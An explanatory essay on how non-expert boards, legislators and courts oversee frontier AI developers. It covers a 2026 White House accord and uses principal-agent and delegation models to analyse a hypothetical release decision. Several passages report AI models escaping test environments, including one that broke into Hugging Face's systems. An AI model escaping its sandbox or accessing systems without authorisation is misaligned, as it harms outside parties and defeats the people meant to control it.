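# Lay oversight of AI developers: choosing and judging experts without being one

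## Who oversees AI developers without being an expert

Lay oversight is the supervision of technical work by people who lack the training to judge it directly. Hospital trustees supervise surgeons this way, and transport ministers supervise aircraft engineers. In artificial intelligence, company directors, trustees, legislators, state attorneys general and voters all have some say over what companies may do when they build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Very few of these people could train such a model or check a claim about its safety.

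A lay overseer is any person or body with authority over a technical decision but without the training to judge it directly. Whether someone counts as lay depends on the decision. For example, a cryptographer on a company's board is an expert on whether a model's stored weights are secure, but a lay overseer on whether the model could help someone grow a dangerous virus.

### Missing information and missing skill

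Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal, and the person who carries it out on the principal's behalf the agent. (The AI industry also uses "agent" for a program that acts on its own, which is always called an "AI agent" here.) A driver who takes a rattling car to a garage is a principal, and the mechanic is her agent. He has two advantages over her: he has looked under the car, and he knows what a worn bearing looks like.

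Disclosure can remove the mechanic's advantage in information. The driver can ask for photographs, the old part, even a video of the whole job. But even with every fact the mechanic has, she still can't tell whether the bearing would have lasted another year. The competence gap, the difference in skill between overseer and expert, persists even when the overseer sees all the data.

Two statements by American officials in autumn 2026 illustrate the difference. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, complained in a lawsuit that the extent of the risk from OpenAI's conduct "is unknown due to OpenAI's lack of transparency", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Documents could supply much of the information he lacked. Several AI executives had warned that their technology could threaten humanity's existence,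 and Senator Josh Hawley said he did not know whether they were right, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. More documents would probably not settle that for him, since specialists who have read the same evidence disagree. He proposed making companies liable for damage by AI agents that they design recklessly. A legislator can vote for such a rule without knowing who is right about extinction, but a court must later decide what was reckless, and judges and jurors are mostly lay people too.

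Four further terms describe what can go wrong between a principal and an expert agent.

Adverse selection happens before the work starts. A patient who needs an operation can't tell a good surgeon from a poor one with the same certificates, so she may choose badly. If she also refuses to pay more for skill she can't see, the better surgeons have a reason to go elsewhere.

Moral hazard comes after the principal has chosen an agent, who can then act against her interest because she can't observe his conduct. A patient under anaesthetic won't know if the surgeon hurries, and a car owner who is at work won't know if the mechanic charges for an oil change he never did.

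A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving it. For example, a patient who recovers after an operation may never learn whether she would have recovered without it, whereas a diner knows by the end of the meal whether the restaurant was good.

In economists' models, bias is the distance between the outcome the expert wants and the one the principal wants. It doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose a surgeon would operate whenever the chance of benefit is above 30%, but the patient, if she knew everything he knows, would agree only above 50%. The bias is 20 percentage points, and it matters whenever the chance of benefit is between those two figures.

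These problems need different remedies. A camera in the garage helps a lot with crude moral hazard, such as the oil change, but much less with a credence good, because the driver needs skill to interpret what she sees. Bias is easier to address than it looks, because a hospital can stop paying surgeons per operation, and the people who make that decision don't need to know anything about surgery.

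### The overseers and their powers

Company directors are closest to the decisions. They appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and they can reserve some decisions for themselves, such as whether to release a model. Some boards answer to trustees, who exercise control for a stated purpose rather than for shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's commercial company in this way, but *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the arrangement, reports that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

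Legislators can bind every developer at once. In mid-September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, and their draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then stopped a bill by Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

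The White House has chosen voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order on testing advanced models before release expressly creates no licence or approval requirement (Built In, *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). In October he set up a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator (Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*). Neither office requires training in machine learning. The task force turned to experts at its first official meeting, asking the president's council of science and technology advisers to study risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks in biosecurity, and risks in the control and accountability of models (Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days to do its work, until about mid-February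 2027.

State attorneys general can attach conditions to an AI developer's corporate restructuring, compel the company to hand over information, and sue it. OpenAI has faced all three. In October 2025, the California Attorney General's office announced that it had secured concessions from OpenAI on safety and the use of charitable assets (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). Delaware approved the same restructuring. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. California served OpenAI with a subpoena at the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*), and Delaware served its own, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging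 Face hack*.

Bonta sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous. He wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices and take away any profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. The judge, another lay overseer, will have to weigh that answer.

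Voters choose most of these officials, directly or indirectly, and can express priorities. In a 2025 Gallup poll that Built In cites, 80% of American adults put rules for AI safety and data security ahead of fast innovation. That is a value judgement that needs no technical skill. The AI issue that gained ground before the 2026 midterm elections was the building of data centres and who pays for their electricity, perhaps partly because households can read their own power bills. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* describes a Senate fight over the issue weeks before polling day. Citizens' panels, small groups of ordinary people whom organisers usually choose by lot, give voters time to hear experts and deliberate, but they can usually only make recommendations.

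### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The document that most directly gives lay people responsibility for safety is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, which has one page of text and one page of signatures. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, and implies nothing about a model's abilities. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump.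 Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Each company commits itself to four layers of "controls and audits". In substance, following the text that webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces almost whole, they are:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being the degree to which a model behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
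2. An internal team, which makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that the company fixes any issues.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees and receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the issues they identify.

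The clause about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly on standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The National Law Review explains that it carries no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and sets up no government certification. The signatories and the administration interpret it differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*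 (Basu, 2026) treats Sacks's interpretation as a claim that the mission has been accomplished.

The task force met the companies on 3 December (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI) and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance, in the White House wording that CNA carried. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The deadlines do add something, because outsiders can now see whether a company has missed one. But their order is odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before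 it has the minimum standards the auditor would check it against, and a board committee that meets on the last permitted day may not have a finished audit to review.

The accord leaves open most of what a lay overseer would want to know. It doesn't specify auditors' qualifications, a test of their independence or the methods they should use, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The National Law Review calls these omissions the framework's principal weakness, though it finds them understandable in so short a document. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor checks whether the controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a developer could pass with weak controls that work as designed.

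The text does not set out how the board committee should work, what it must do when an auditor reports a serious problem, or what its members must know. Members must be independent, which addresses bias but not the competence gap. Independence may even widen that gap, because the people who understand frontier models best mostly work for companies that build them. The committee also has two sets of experts to judge, the internal team and the outside auditor, so adverse selection recurs at the committee level, when members choose whom to trust about the controls.

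There is still a reasonable case for building oversight this way. A duty to have working controls and independent tests will probably stay useful longer than a detailed technical rule, which the next generation of models could make obsolete. The National Law Review makes this argument, though it acknowledges that a company faces no consequences for ignoring a voluntary promise.

### An invented release decision

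In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer's board has set up the committee that the accord describes. No new model can be released without the committee's approval, a power that the accord doesn't mention. The five members are a former head of a bank, a commercial lawyer, a former hospital manager, a retired diplomat, and a computer scientist who works on databases and has never trained a large model.

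The company has finished a new model. The chief executive wants to release it now, and the head of the safety team wants three more months to test and fix it. The committee must approve the release or delay it. Everyone agrees that releasing now instead of in three months is worth $1 billion, and that a serious failure would cost $1,000 billion, counting harm to people outside the company.

Write *p* for the probability of a serious failure if the model goes out now, and *q* for the probability if it goes out after the three months. Everything else about the model's value is the same either way and drops out. In billions of dollars, releasing now is better when

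1 − 1,000*p* > −1,000*q*, which is the same as *p* − *q* < 1/1,000.

The committee should delay if three more months would cut the chance of a serious failure by more than 0.1 percentage points. That threshold is the cost of the delay divided by the cost of a failure, so it would be one percentage point if a failure cost $100 billion.

The quantity that counts is the reduction in risk, and this is easy to get wrong. If the risk is 0.3% now and would be 0.1% after the extra work, delay avoids an expected loss of $2 billion at a price of $1 billion, and the committee should wait. If the risk is 2% now and would still be 1.95% in three months, delay avoids only $0.5 billion, and waiting isn't worth it, even though this model is far more dangerous. (A committee that believed the 2% figure ought to ask whether to release the model at all, since the expected loss is about $20 billion.)

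The chief executive's advice is biased because shareholders would bear only part of the loss. Suppose the company is worth $200 billion. Its shareholders can lose no more than that, so a chief executive who acts faithfully for them would accept delay only if it reduced the risk by more than 1 in 200, or 0.5 percentage points. The committee's threshold is 0.1 points. The bias is the 0.4-point gap between the two thresholds, and for any risk reduction in that range, the chief executive will sincerely recommend release when the committee should delay.

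The release is also a credence good. Even at a risk of 2%, twenty times the threshold figure, 98 releases in 100 would pass without a serious failure, so after a year without one, the committee would still know very little about whether it had decided well.

Even if management closed the information gap by handing over every test log, transcript and internal message about the model, four of the members still couldn't use them to estimate *p* − *q*. The computer scientist could follow some of the material, so her colleagues would be tempted to vote as she does, even though the question lies outside her speciality.

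## Deciding what to keep and what to delegate

Lay overseers usually handle a gap in expertise by dividing the work with experts. The experts estimate how likely each outcome is, and the overseers decide which risks are acceptable. Schroeder's *The Limits of Democratizing Science* gives two reasons for a similar split between scientists and the public. Scientists get little training in ethical or political values, so they have no clear claim to expertise about them, and in a democracy the public has a right to a say in value judgements that affect policy. For example, citizens should help decide how sure anyone must be that a Covid vaccine works before offering it, but they shouldn't vote on whether it prevents infections.

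The point about training applies equally to a developer's engineers. The democratic argument fits a company board less well, because nobody elected the hypothetical committee's five members and the people a failure would hurt had no part in choosing them.

### Setting the threshold

The committee's 0.1% threshold applies to the avoidable risk, which is the part that three more months of work would remove. If that work would remove all of the risk, the avoidable risk equals the probability of a serious failure, and the rule becomes the textbook one of approving if that probability is below the benefit divided by the loss.

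The $1,000 billion figure for the loss depends on what the members think a life is worth, and on whether one catastrophe is worse than many small accidents that do the same total damage. No test of the model can produce it. If the members value the loss ten times higher, at $10,000 billion, the threshold falls to 0.01%.

This helps the committee see which part of a dispute it should settle itself. Suppose the chief executive and the head of safety both put the avoidable risk at 0.05%, but he values the loss at $1,000 billion and wants to release, while she values it at $10,000 billion and wants to wait. The committee can settle this without knowing any machine learning, and more testing can't settle it for them. Now suppose they agree on $1,000 billion, but he estimates the avoidable risk at 0.02% and she estimates it at 0.3%. This dispute is factual, so the members can't settle it by consulting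 their own values and have to work out whose estimate is better.

Sometimes a factual dispute doesn't affect the decision. If the two estimates of the risk are 0.02% and 0.08%, a threshold of 0.1% means release and a threshold of 0.01% means delay, whichever estimate is right. So the committee should probably write down its threshold before it hears any estimates, which also makes it harder for members to pick a threshold that gives the answer they already wanted.

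### Value judgements inside the estimates

The main objection to this division of labour is that values affect the estimates themselves. Philosophers call the problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

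Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the value judgments to the people who act on them. The threshold rule relies on this reply. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's argument, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is what she says it is.

Heather Douglas made a more practical objection in 2000, that value judgements come in much earlier, when researchers are still describing their data. In one of her examples, pathologists looked at the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Someone has to classify the borderline slides, and a pathologist who calls them malignant will make the chemical look more dangerous. A policymaker who later receives a single probability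 can't see those choices.

The same thing could easily happen in the release decision. Suppose the safety team asks the new model for help with growing a dangerous virus, and some of its answers are ambiguous. The team estimates the avoidable risk at 0.06% if it treats those answers as harmless and 0.14% if it treats them as dangerous. The threshold of 0.1% lies between the two, so whoever classifies the ambiguous answers in effect makes the release decision.

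In 2013, Gregor Betz defended the older ideal by arguing that scientists can hedge their findings until no contested value judgement remains. Here, the team would report both figures and explain why they differ, and the committee could say which mistake it would rather risk. This works well for a choice that somebody has noticed, but a long evaluation involves hundreds of small choices, and nobody could report every combination. A reasonable compromise is for the committee to ask which choices could move the estimate across its threshold, and to make only those itself.

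The experts may also disagree with the values they receive. Schroeder argues that disagreement alone doesn't entitle scientists to reject the public's values, because deferring to someone means little if you do it only when you agree. But he thinks they may reject racist or misogynistic values, since the public's authority rests on the equality of citizens and such values contradict it. If the same holds inside a company, the safety team should use the committee's figure of $1,000 billion even if it thinks that is too low, but it could refuse an instruction to give deaths in one ethnic group less weight than deaths in another.

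### What biased advice is worth

Even if the committee settles every question of value, it still depends on what the experts choose to tell it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard economic model of this problem. In its simplest version, the expert knows a number between 0 and 1, called the state. The overseer knows only that every value is equally likely. The overseer wants an action equal to the state, and the expert wants one higher by *b*, the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the action they wanted. The expert can say anything without penalty, and the overseer can't check it.

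To apply this model to the invented case, suppose the committee must also choose how widely to release the new system, from 0 (company staff only) to 1 (anyone who will pay). The safer the system, the wider the best release. The chief executive knows how wide the best release is but wants one 0.1 wider.

If the committee decides alone, its best choice is 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or 0.083.

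Listening is better, but the chief executive can't credibly give an exact figure. If the committee believed him, he would add 0.1; if it subtracted 0.1, he would add 0.2, and so on. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by behaving differently, the expert in effect reports only which interval the state lies in. With a bias of 0.1, he can distinguish at most two intervals, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1. The committee then chooses the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. When the state is exactly 0.3, the chief executive wants 0.4, halfway between those two actions, so he is indifferent between them. Below 0.3 he prefers 0.15 and above it he prefers 0.65, so he has no reason to lie. The committee's average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031.

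In this equilibrium the committee loses a lot of detail, though it isn't fooled, and the chief executive is worse off too. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, note that the expert's average loss always equals the overseer's plus *b*², which is 0.041 here. If the chief executive could commit to reporting the exact truth, he would lose only 0.010 and the committee would lose nothing. So a chief executive might have selfish reasons to welcome checks on what he tells the board.

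At a bias of 0.3, no informative advice is credible. Suppose the committee tried to get him to say only "narrow" or "wide", with the dividing line at some state *t*. It would respond with *t*/2 or (1 + *t*)/2, and the point halfway between those is *t*/2 + 0.25. When the state is just below *t*, he wants about *t* + 0.3, which is always above the halfway point, so he says "wide" when he should say "narrow". Any dividing line fails in this way, and the committee might as well decide alone. (This is for one adviser; several who compete may reveal more.)

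Goltsman and colleagues find that a neutral go-between can preserve some of the value of a biased expert's advice. The go-between hears the expert in private and passes on a recommendation with some randomness added. The randomness makes the effects of exaggerating less predictable, so the expert has less reason to do it. At a bias of 0.3, the best such arrangement reduces the overseer's loss from 0.083 to 0.070.

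The bias can also change with circumstances. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, consider a regional manager who wants to expand more than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong. In their main example, if a study fully revealed demand, she could credibly distinguish five levels of local readiness when demand was weak, but none when it was strong. Similarly, an AI company's chief executive may give the least informative advice about safety when the market for a new model looks best.

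### Letting the expert decide

The committee could instead let the chief executive choose the breadth himself. He will always go 0.1 too wide, so the committee's loss is 0.1², or 0.010, about a third of its loss when it hears his advice and makes the choice itself. The loss is smaller because his choice reflects everything he knows, while his advice tells the committee only which of two intervals the state lies in.

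Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a principal does better by delegating a decision than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. In the standard case, delegating beats asking for advice at every bias where advice is of any use, and it beats deciding alone up to a bias of about 0.29. At a bias of 0.3, delegating gives her an expected loss of 0.090, slightly more than deciding alone.

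Limiting the expert's freedom improves on this. The economist Bengt Holmström began the study of optimal delegation in the late 1970s. In the standard case, the best rule lets the expert choose any action up to a ceiling of 1 − *b*. With a bias of 0.3 the ceiling is 0.7, so the chief executive gets the breadth he wants when the state is below 0.4, and 0.7 otherwise. Jain and Roy give the loss as *b*² − (4/3)*b*³, which is 0.054 here. The ceiling falls as the bias grows, and once the bias reaches 0.5 the expert should have no discretion.

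| Overseer's average loss | Bias 0.1 | Bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Listen, then decide | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Delegate completely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Delegate up to a ceiling | 0.009 | 0.054 |

So even a strongly biased expert can be worth delegating to, within limits that the overseer sets beforehand. But the overseer may find it hard to keep to those limits. If the chief executive chooses 0.6 when his bias is 0.3, the committee can infer that the state is 0.3, and it will be tempted to cut the release to 0.3. If he expects that, he will choose differently, and the committee will again be receiving only advice. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

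That result concerns decisions on a sliding scale, so it need not count against a committee whose main power is a veto over releases. Whether to release now or in three months is a yes/no question. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 70% chance that the avoidable risk is 0.02%, a 10% chance that it's 0.3%, and a 20% chance that it's 1%. The average is 0.244%, so without advice the committee would delay. The chief executive, who answers to shareholders, recommends release whenever the avoidable risk is below 0.5%. If he says "release", the 1% case is ruled out, the average falls to 0.055%, and the committee should agree. It will sometimes approve a model with an avoidable risk of 0.3%, which is a mistake by its own standard, but it does $0.36 billion better on average than if it always delayed.

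In this example, following his advice has the same result as delegating to him, and the veto makes no difference. But if the chances were 40% for 0.02%, 40% for 0.3% and 20% for 1%, the average after he said "release" would be 0.16%. The committee should then overrule him and delay, and it would be glad to have kept the power. (Whether it really controls the decision is another matter, if management supplies everything it knows.)

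### The ally principle and its exceptions

If bias makes delegation worse, the obvious advice is to delegate to people who share your aims, which political scientists call the ally principle. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) defines it as the claim that the principal prefers to appoint less biased agents. In the standard case, the principle holds for equally expert candidates, because even the best delegation rule serves the principal less well as the agent's bias grows, until delegation is worthless.

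Anesi and Seidmann show that an overseer choosing between two people with the same bias can do better with the one who knows less. This can happen at intermediate levels of bias, when the less informed person is an amateur, meaning someone who can't tell certain states of the world apart.

In the standard case, with a bias of 0.2, delegating to a full expert under the best ceiling gives an expected loss of 0.029. Suppose instead that the overseer delegates to an amateur with the same bias, who can tell only whether the state is above or below 0.5, and lets him choose between 0.25 and 0.75. When the state is in the lower half, he expects it to be 0.25 and wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so he makes the choice the overseer would have made. He does the same in the upper half, and the expected loss is 0.021. Given the same two options, a full expert would wrongly pick 0.75 whenever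 the state was between 0.3 and 0.5. I wouldn't read this as a general case for ignorant advisers, because the result depends on exactly what the amateur doesn't know.

Another exception arises when the expert has to investigate to find the answer. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a president who appoints a minister to choose between two policies. Both want the correct policy, but they may differ in how confident they are about which one it is, and only the minister can investigate, which takes him effort.

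Suppose the correct policy is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and investigating reduces the minister's payoff by 0.2. The president is 90% sure of one policy. A minister who is equally sure of it expects to gain only 0.1 from finding out which is correct, so he doesn't investigate, and by the president's estimate he is wrong 10% of the time. A minister who thinks each policy is equally likely to be correct expects to gain 0.5, so he investigates and chooses correctly.

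In their fuller model, experts can also choose what kind of evidence to look for, and their initial opinions affect what they find and decide. The best appointee then leans the same way as the president, but less strongly. Ilinov and colleagues show that a difference in preferences can have the same benefit as a difference in beliefs. A committee inclined to approve a release might therefore want a reviewer who is somewhat less inclined to do so. Someone who shares the members' confidence may not look hard, and a committed opponent may look mainly for reasons to refuse.

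### What the models assume

All these results require the overseer to know something about the expert's bias or, in Ilinov and colleagues' case, his opinions. That is often realistic. Lay directors, for example, need no technical training to learn a lot about a chief executive's bias from his pay and shareholdings.

They may not need an exact figure. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who doesn't know how likely each state is and wants to limit her worst-case loss. Her best rule always lets the expert take a low default action, forbids the actions just above it, and sometimes allows a range of higher actions, with limits drawn at random. Because of the gap, the expert can't push the decision up a little every time, and he leaves the default only when the case is strong. The same rule remains best if the principal knows only an upper limit on the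 expert's bias. A board would struggle to defend random limits, but it could use the gap, for example by allowing only a small trial or a broad release that meets a much higher standard.

The assumption that the expert is competent is harder to relax. In the standard model, he knows the state exactly. If the chief executive's estimates of the best breadth are typically off by about 0.27, too high as often as too low, the committee loses as much by delegating as by ignoring him and choosing 0.5, even if his bias is only 0.1. The committee cannot learn the size of those errors from his pay and shareholdings, and it lacks the skill to measure them directly.

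## Choosing an expert whose skill you cannot judge

The hypothetical committee can't judge the head of safety's estimates any better than the chief executive's, so it decides to hire its own technical adviser to study the test results and recommend release or delay. An outsider may be less biased than the company's managers, but the members would struggle to tell a good adviser from a bad one.

### Paying for results

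A farmer who can't judge a driller's skill can offer to pay only if the well produces water. This works because the result comes quickly and depends heavily on the driller.

Neither is true of the release decision. Suppose a careful review would cost the adviser $50,000 worth of effort and would cut the chance of a serious failure in the first year from 1% to 0.1%. The committee offers her a bonus if the year passes without a serious failure. Careful work raises her chance of getting the bonus by only 0.9 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $50,000/0.009, or about $5.6 million, to justify her effort. A careless adviser would still collect it 99% of the time. A fine for failure would cost the committee less, but it would have to be just as large, and few advisers could pay it.

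If the adviser recommends delay, the committee may never learn what an immediate release would have done. Zermeño Vallés (2012), in *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem*, studies an expert who assesses a project when nobody can learn its prospects unless it goes ahead. An expert who advises against the project has to be paid the same fee whether or not it would have succeeded, which weakens her reason to investigate. The best contract therefore distorts the decision in favour of going ahead, because only then can the fee depend on whether she was right. This is perverse for a dangerous product, since the committee would be releasing some models partly to find out whether its adviser had done her job.

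When results come too late or not at all, a client can instead hire several experts and pay them for agreeing with each other. *Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021) shows that the cheapest such contract pays only when all the reports match. The US National Science Foundation tried something similar in 2013, when it asked grant applicants to rank each other's proposals and rewarded those whose rankings were close to the overall ranking.

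Suppose two advisers must each say whether a model is safe, both answers are equally likely, and a careful review gives the right one 80% of the time. Two careful advisers agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while one who guesses agrees with a careful colleague 50% of the time. Being careful therefore raises an adviser's chance of agreeing with a careful colleague by 18 percentage points, so a bonus of about $280,000 for agreement is enough to cover $50,000 of effort ($50,000 / 0.18).

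But suppose everyone thinks beforehand that the model is 90% likely to be safe. A careful adviser still matches a careful colleague 68% of the time, but one who says "safe" without looking matches her 74% of the time. No bonus for matching will then make it worthwhile for the adviser to do the work. Azrieli acknowledges a related weakness, that all the experts could give the same answer without investigating. He notes that this is harder if they can't communicate and no answer stands out. But when danger is rare, "safe" is the obvious answer, so experts could settle on it even without communicating.

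### Selecting good types and sanctioning poor performance

A principal who can't pay for results can still decide whom to hire and whom to keep. In the chapter *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, first published in 1999, Fearon (2012) calls one person accountable to another if she is obliged to act on the other's behalf and the other can reward or punish her for how she does it. One of his examples is a chief executive's accountability to the board. The power to dismiss someone can serve two purposes. One is to sanction poor performance, using the threat of dismissal to make whoever holds the job work harder. The other is to select good types, using what the principal has seen to keep people who are likely to do well in future.

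Choosing able advisers can conflict with motivating them to work. Suppose a committee threatens to dismiss lazy advisers, and a very able one has been lazy this year. Her likely replacement is mediocre, so dismissing her would get the committee worse advice next year. If she knows this, the threat won't worry her much.

Fearon argues that elections are better understood as a way to select good politicians when voters can barely observe or interpret what politicians do, and when voters can partly see how candidates differ. The first condition fits the committee well. The second fits less clearly, because candidates for the adviser's job surely differ, but the members may not see how.

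Meirowitz (2003), in *Accountability and representation in repeated elections with uncertain policy constraints*, disputes the conclusion. In his model, voters see a government's policy but not the constraints it faced, so they can't tell a sensible compromise from a self-serving one. They still do better by re-electing governments only for certain policies than by always choosing the party that looked best at the start. He also cites Timothy Besley and Anne Case's finding that American governors tend to shirk on fiscal policy when term limits prevent re-election, which suggests that the threat of dismissal affects conduct. But voters can compare their taxes with those in the next state, and the committee has no such comparison for a risk that hasn't materialised.

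Besley, an economist, put both purposes into one framework in his 2006 book *Principled Agents*. Some politicians share the voters' aims and some don't, and voters can't tell which are which. An election may lead politicians who don't share those aims to behave well in their first term to win another, or it may expose them and let voters replace them.

A simple example shows how these effects trade off. Suppose half of all advisers share the committee's aims, each adviser makes one decision before her contract comes up for renewal and one after it, and the committee can see misconduct. If the advisers who don't share its aims behave well at first, every first decision is good, but the committee renews everyone and only half of the second decisions are good. If they misbehave at once, only half of the first decisions are good, but the committee replaces them from the same pool and 75% of the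 second decisions are good. Good early behaviour is therefore better for the committee unless the second decision matters more than twice as much as the first. If each new model is much more dangerous than the last, the committee might prefer to find out early which advisers share its aims.

Strong incentives can also hide skill. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) studies politicians whose results depend on both ability and effort. Suppose an able adviser's report is worth 8 points with little effort and 9 with great effort, while a weak adviser's is worth 4 and 8. Pressure improves both reports but shrinks the gap from 4 points to 1, so the committee learns less about whom to keep. If effort helps able advisers more than weak ones, pressure instead makes them easier to tell apart.

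Econlib's *The Red Herring* (2008), a review of Besley's book, objects that politicians get the same salary however well they perform, and attributes this poor incentive to voters' irrationality. The difficulty of measuring performance might explain the flat salary, but it also makes the threat of dismissal less effective.

Good results therefore depend mostly on selection. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) find that voters can get good results in the long run even where incentives can never fully discipline opportunists, because selection dominates. But their voters observe how well each incumbent has done, and the committee mostly can't, so it has to rely more on choosing well at the start. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge also recommends this. *Political Representation* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2006) summarises her "selection" model: people come to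 politics with motives of their own, so voters should look for representatives who already want the right things and worry less about controlling them afterwards.

### Pandering

An expert who wants to keep her job has a reason to do what political economists call pandering, which is giving the advice a good expert would usually give even when her own evidence supports different advice.

Suppose the committee initially thinks there is a 70% chance that release is right. Half the advisers it might hire are excellent and always know the answer. The other half are mediocre and get it right 80% of the time. Each adviser knows which kind she is and cares only about having her contract renewed. The committee can't tell the two kinds apart, so it renews an adviser's contract if it now thinks she is more than 50% likely to be excellent, since 50% is the chance for a new adviser.

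If everyone is honest, excellent advisers recommend release 70% of the time and mediocre ones 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A recommendation to release therefore raises the chance that the adviser is excellent to 53%, and a recommendation to delay lowers it to 44%. If the committee never finds out whether the adviser was right, it will renew the adviser's appointment after "release" and dismiss the adviser after "delay".

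When a mediocre adviser's tests point to delay, there is a 63% chance that delay is right. But she would lose the job if she said that, so she recommends release.

She would behave better if the committee might learn the truth before it decides on her contract. Suppose it does so with probability *f*, and then keeps advisers who were right and dismisses those who were wrong. Honesty keeps her the job with probability 0.63*f*, and pandering with probability 1 − 0.63*f*. She'll be honest only if *f* is above 79%. Even an excellent adviser, who knows that delay is right, will say so only if *f* is above 50%. For a release decision, *f* is probably close to zero. (Not everyone need pander. Once the committee expects some pandering, a recommendation to delay looks more like the work of an excellent adviser, so fewer mediocre ones have a reason to avoid it.)

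The example follows the logic of *Leadership and Pandering* (Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, 2001), which studies a president or governor seeking re-election. An article on the research from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2011) calls the difference in how voters treat the two choices an "asymmetric burden of proof".

The distortion doesn't always favour the popular choice. Canes-Wrone and her colleagues find that an executive sometimes has an electoral reason to choose a policy that is unpopular and bad for voters. Zermeño Vallés finds that when experts care about their reputations and may be charlatans with no relevant information, the principal departs from her initial view too often. So the committee can't correct for pandering just by trusting the adviser who disagrees with it.

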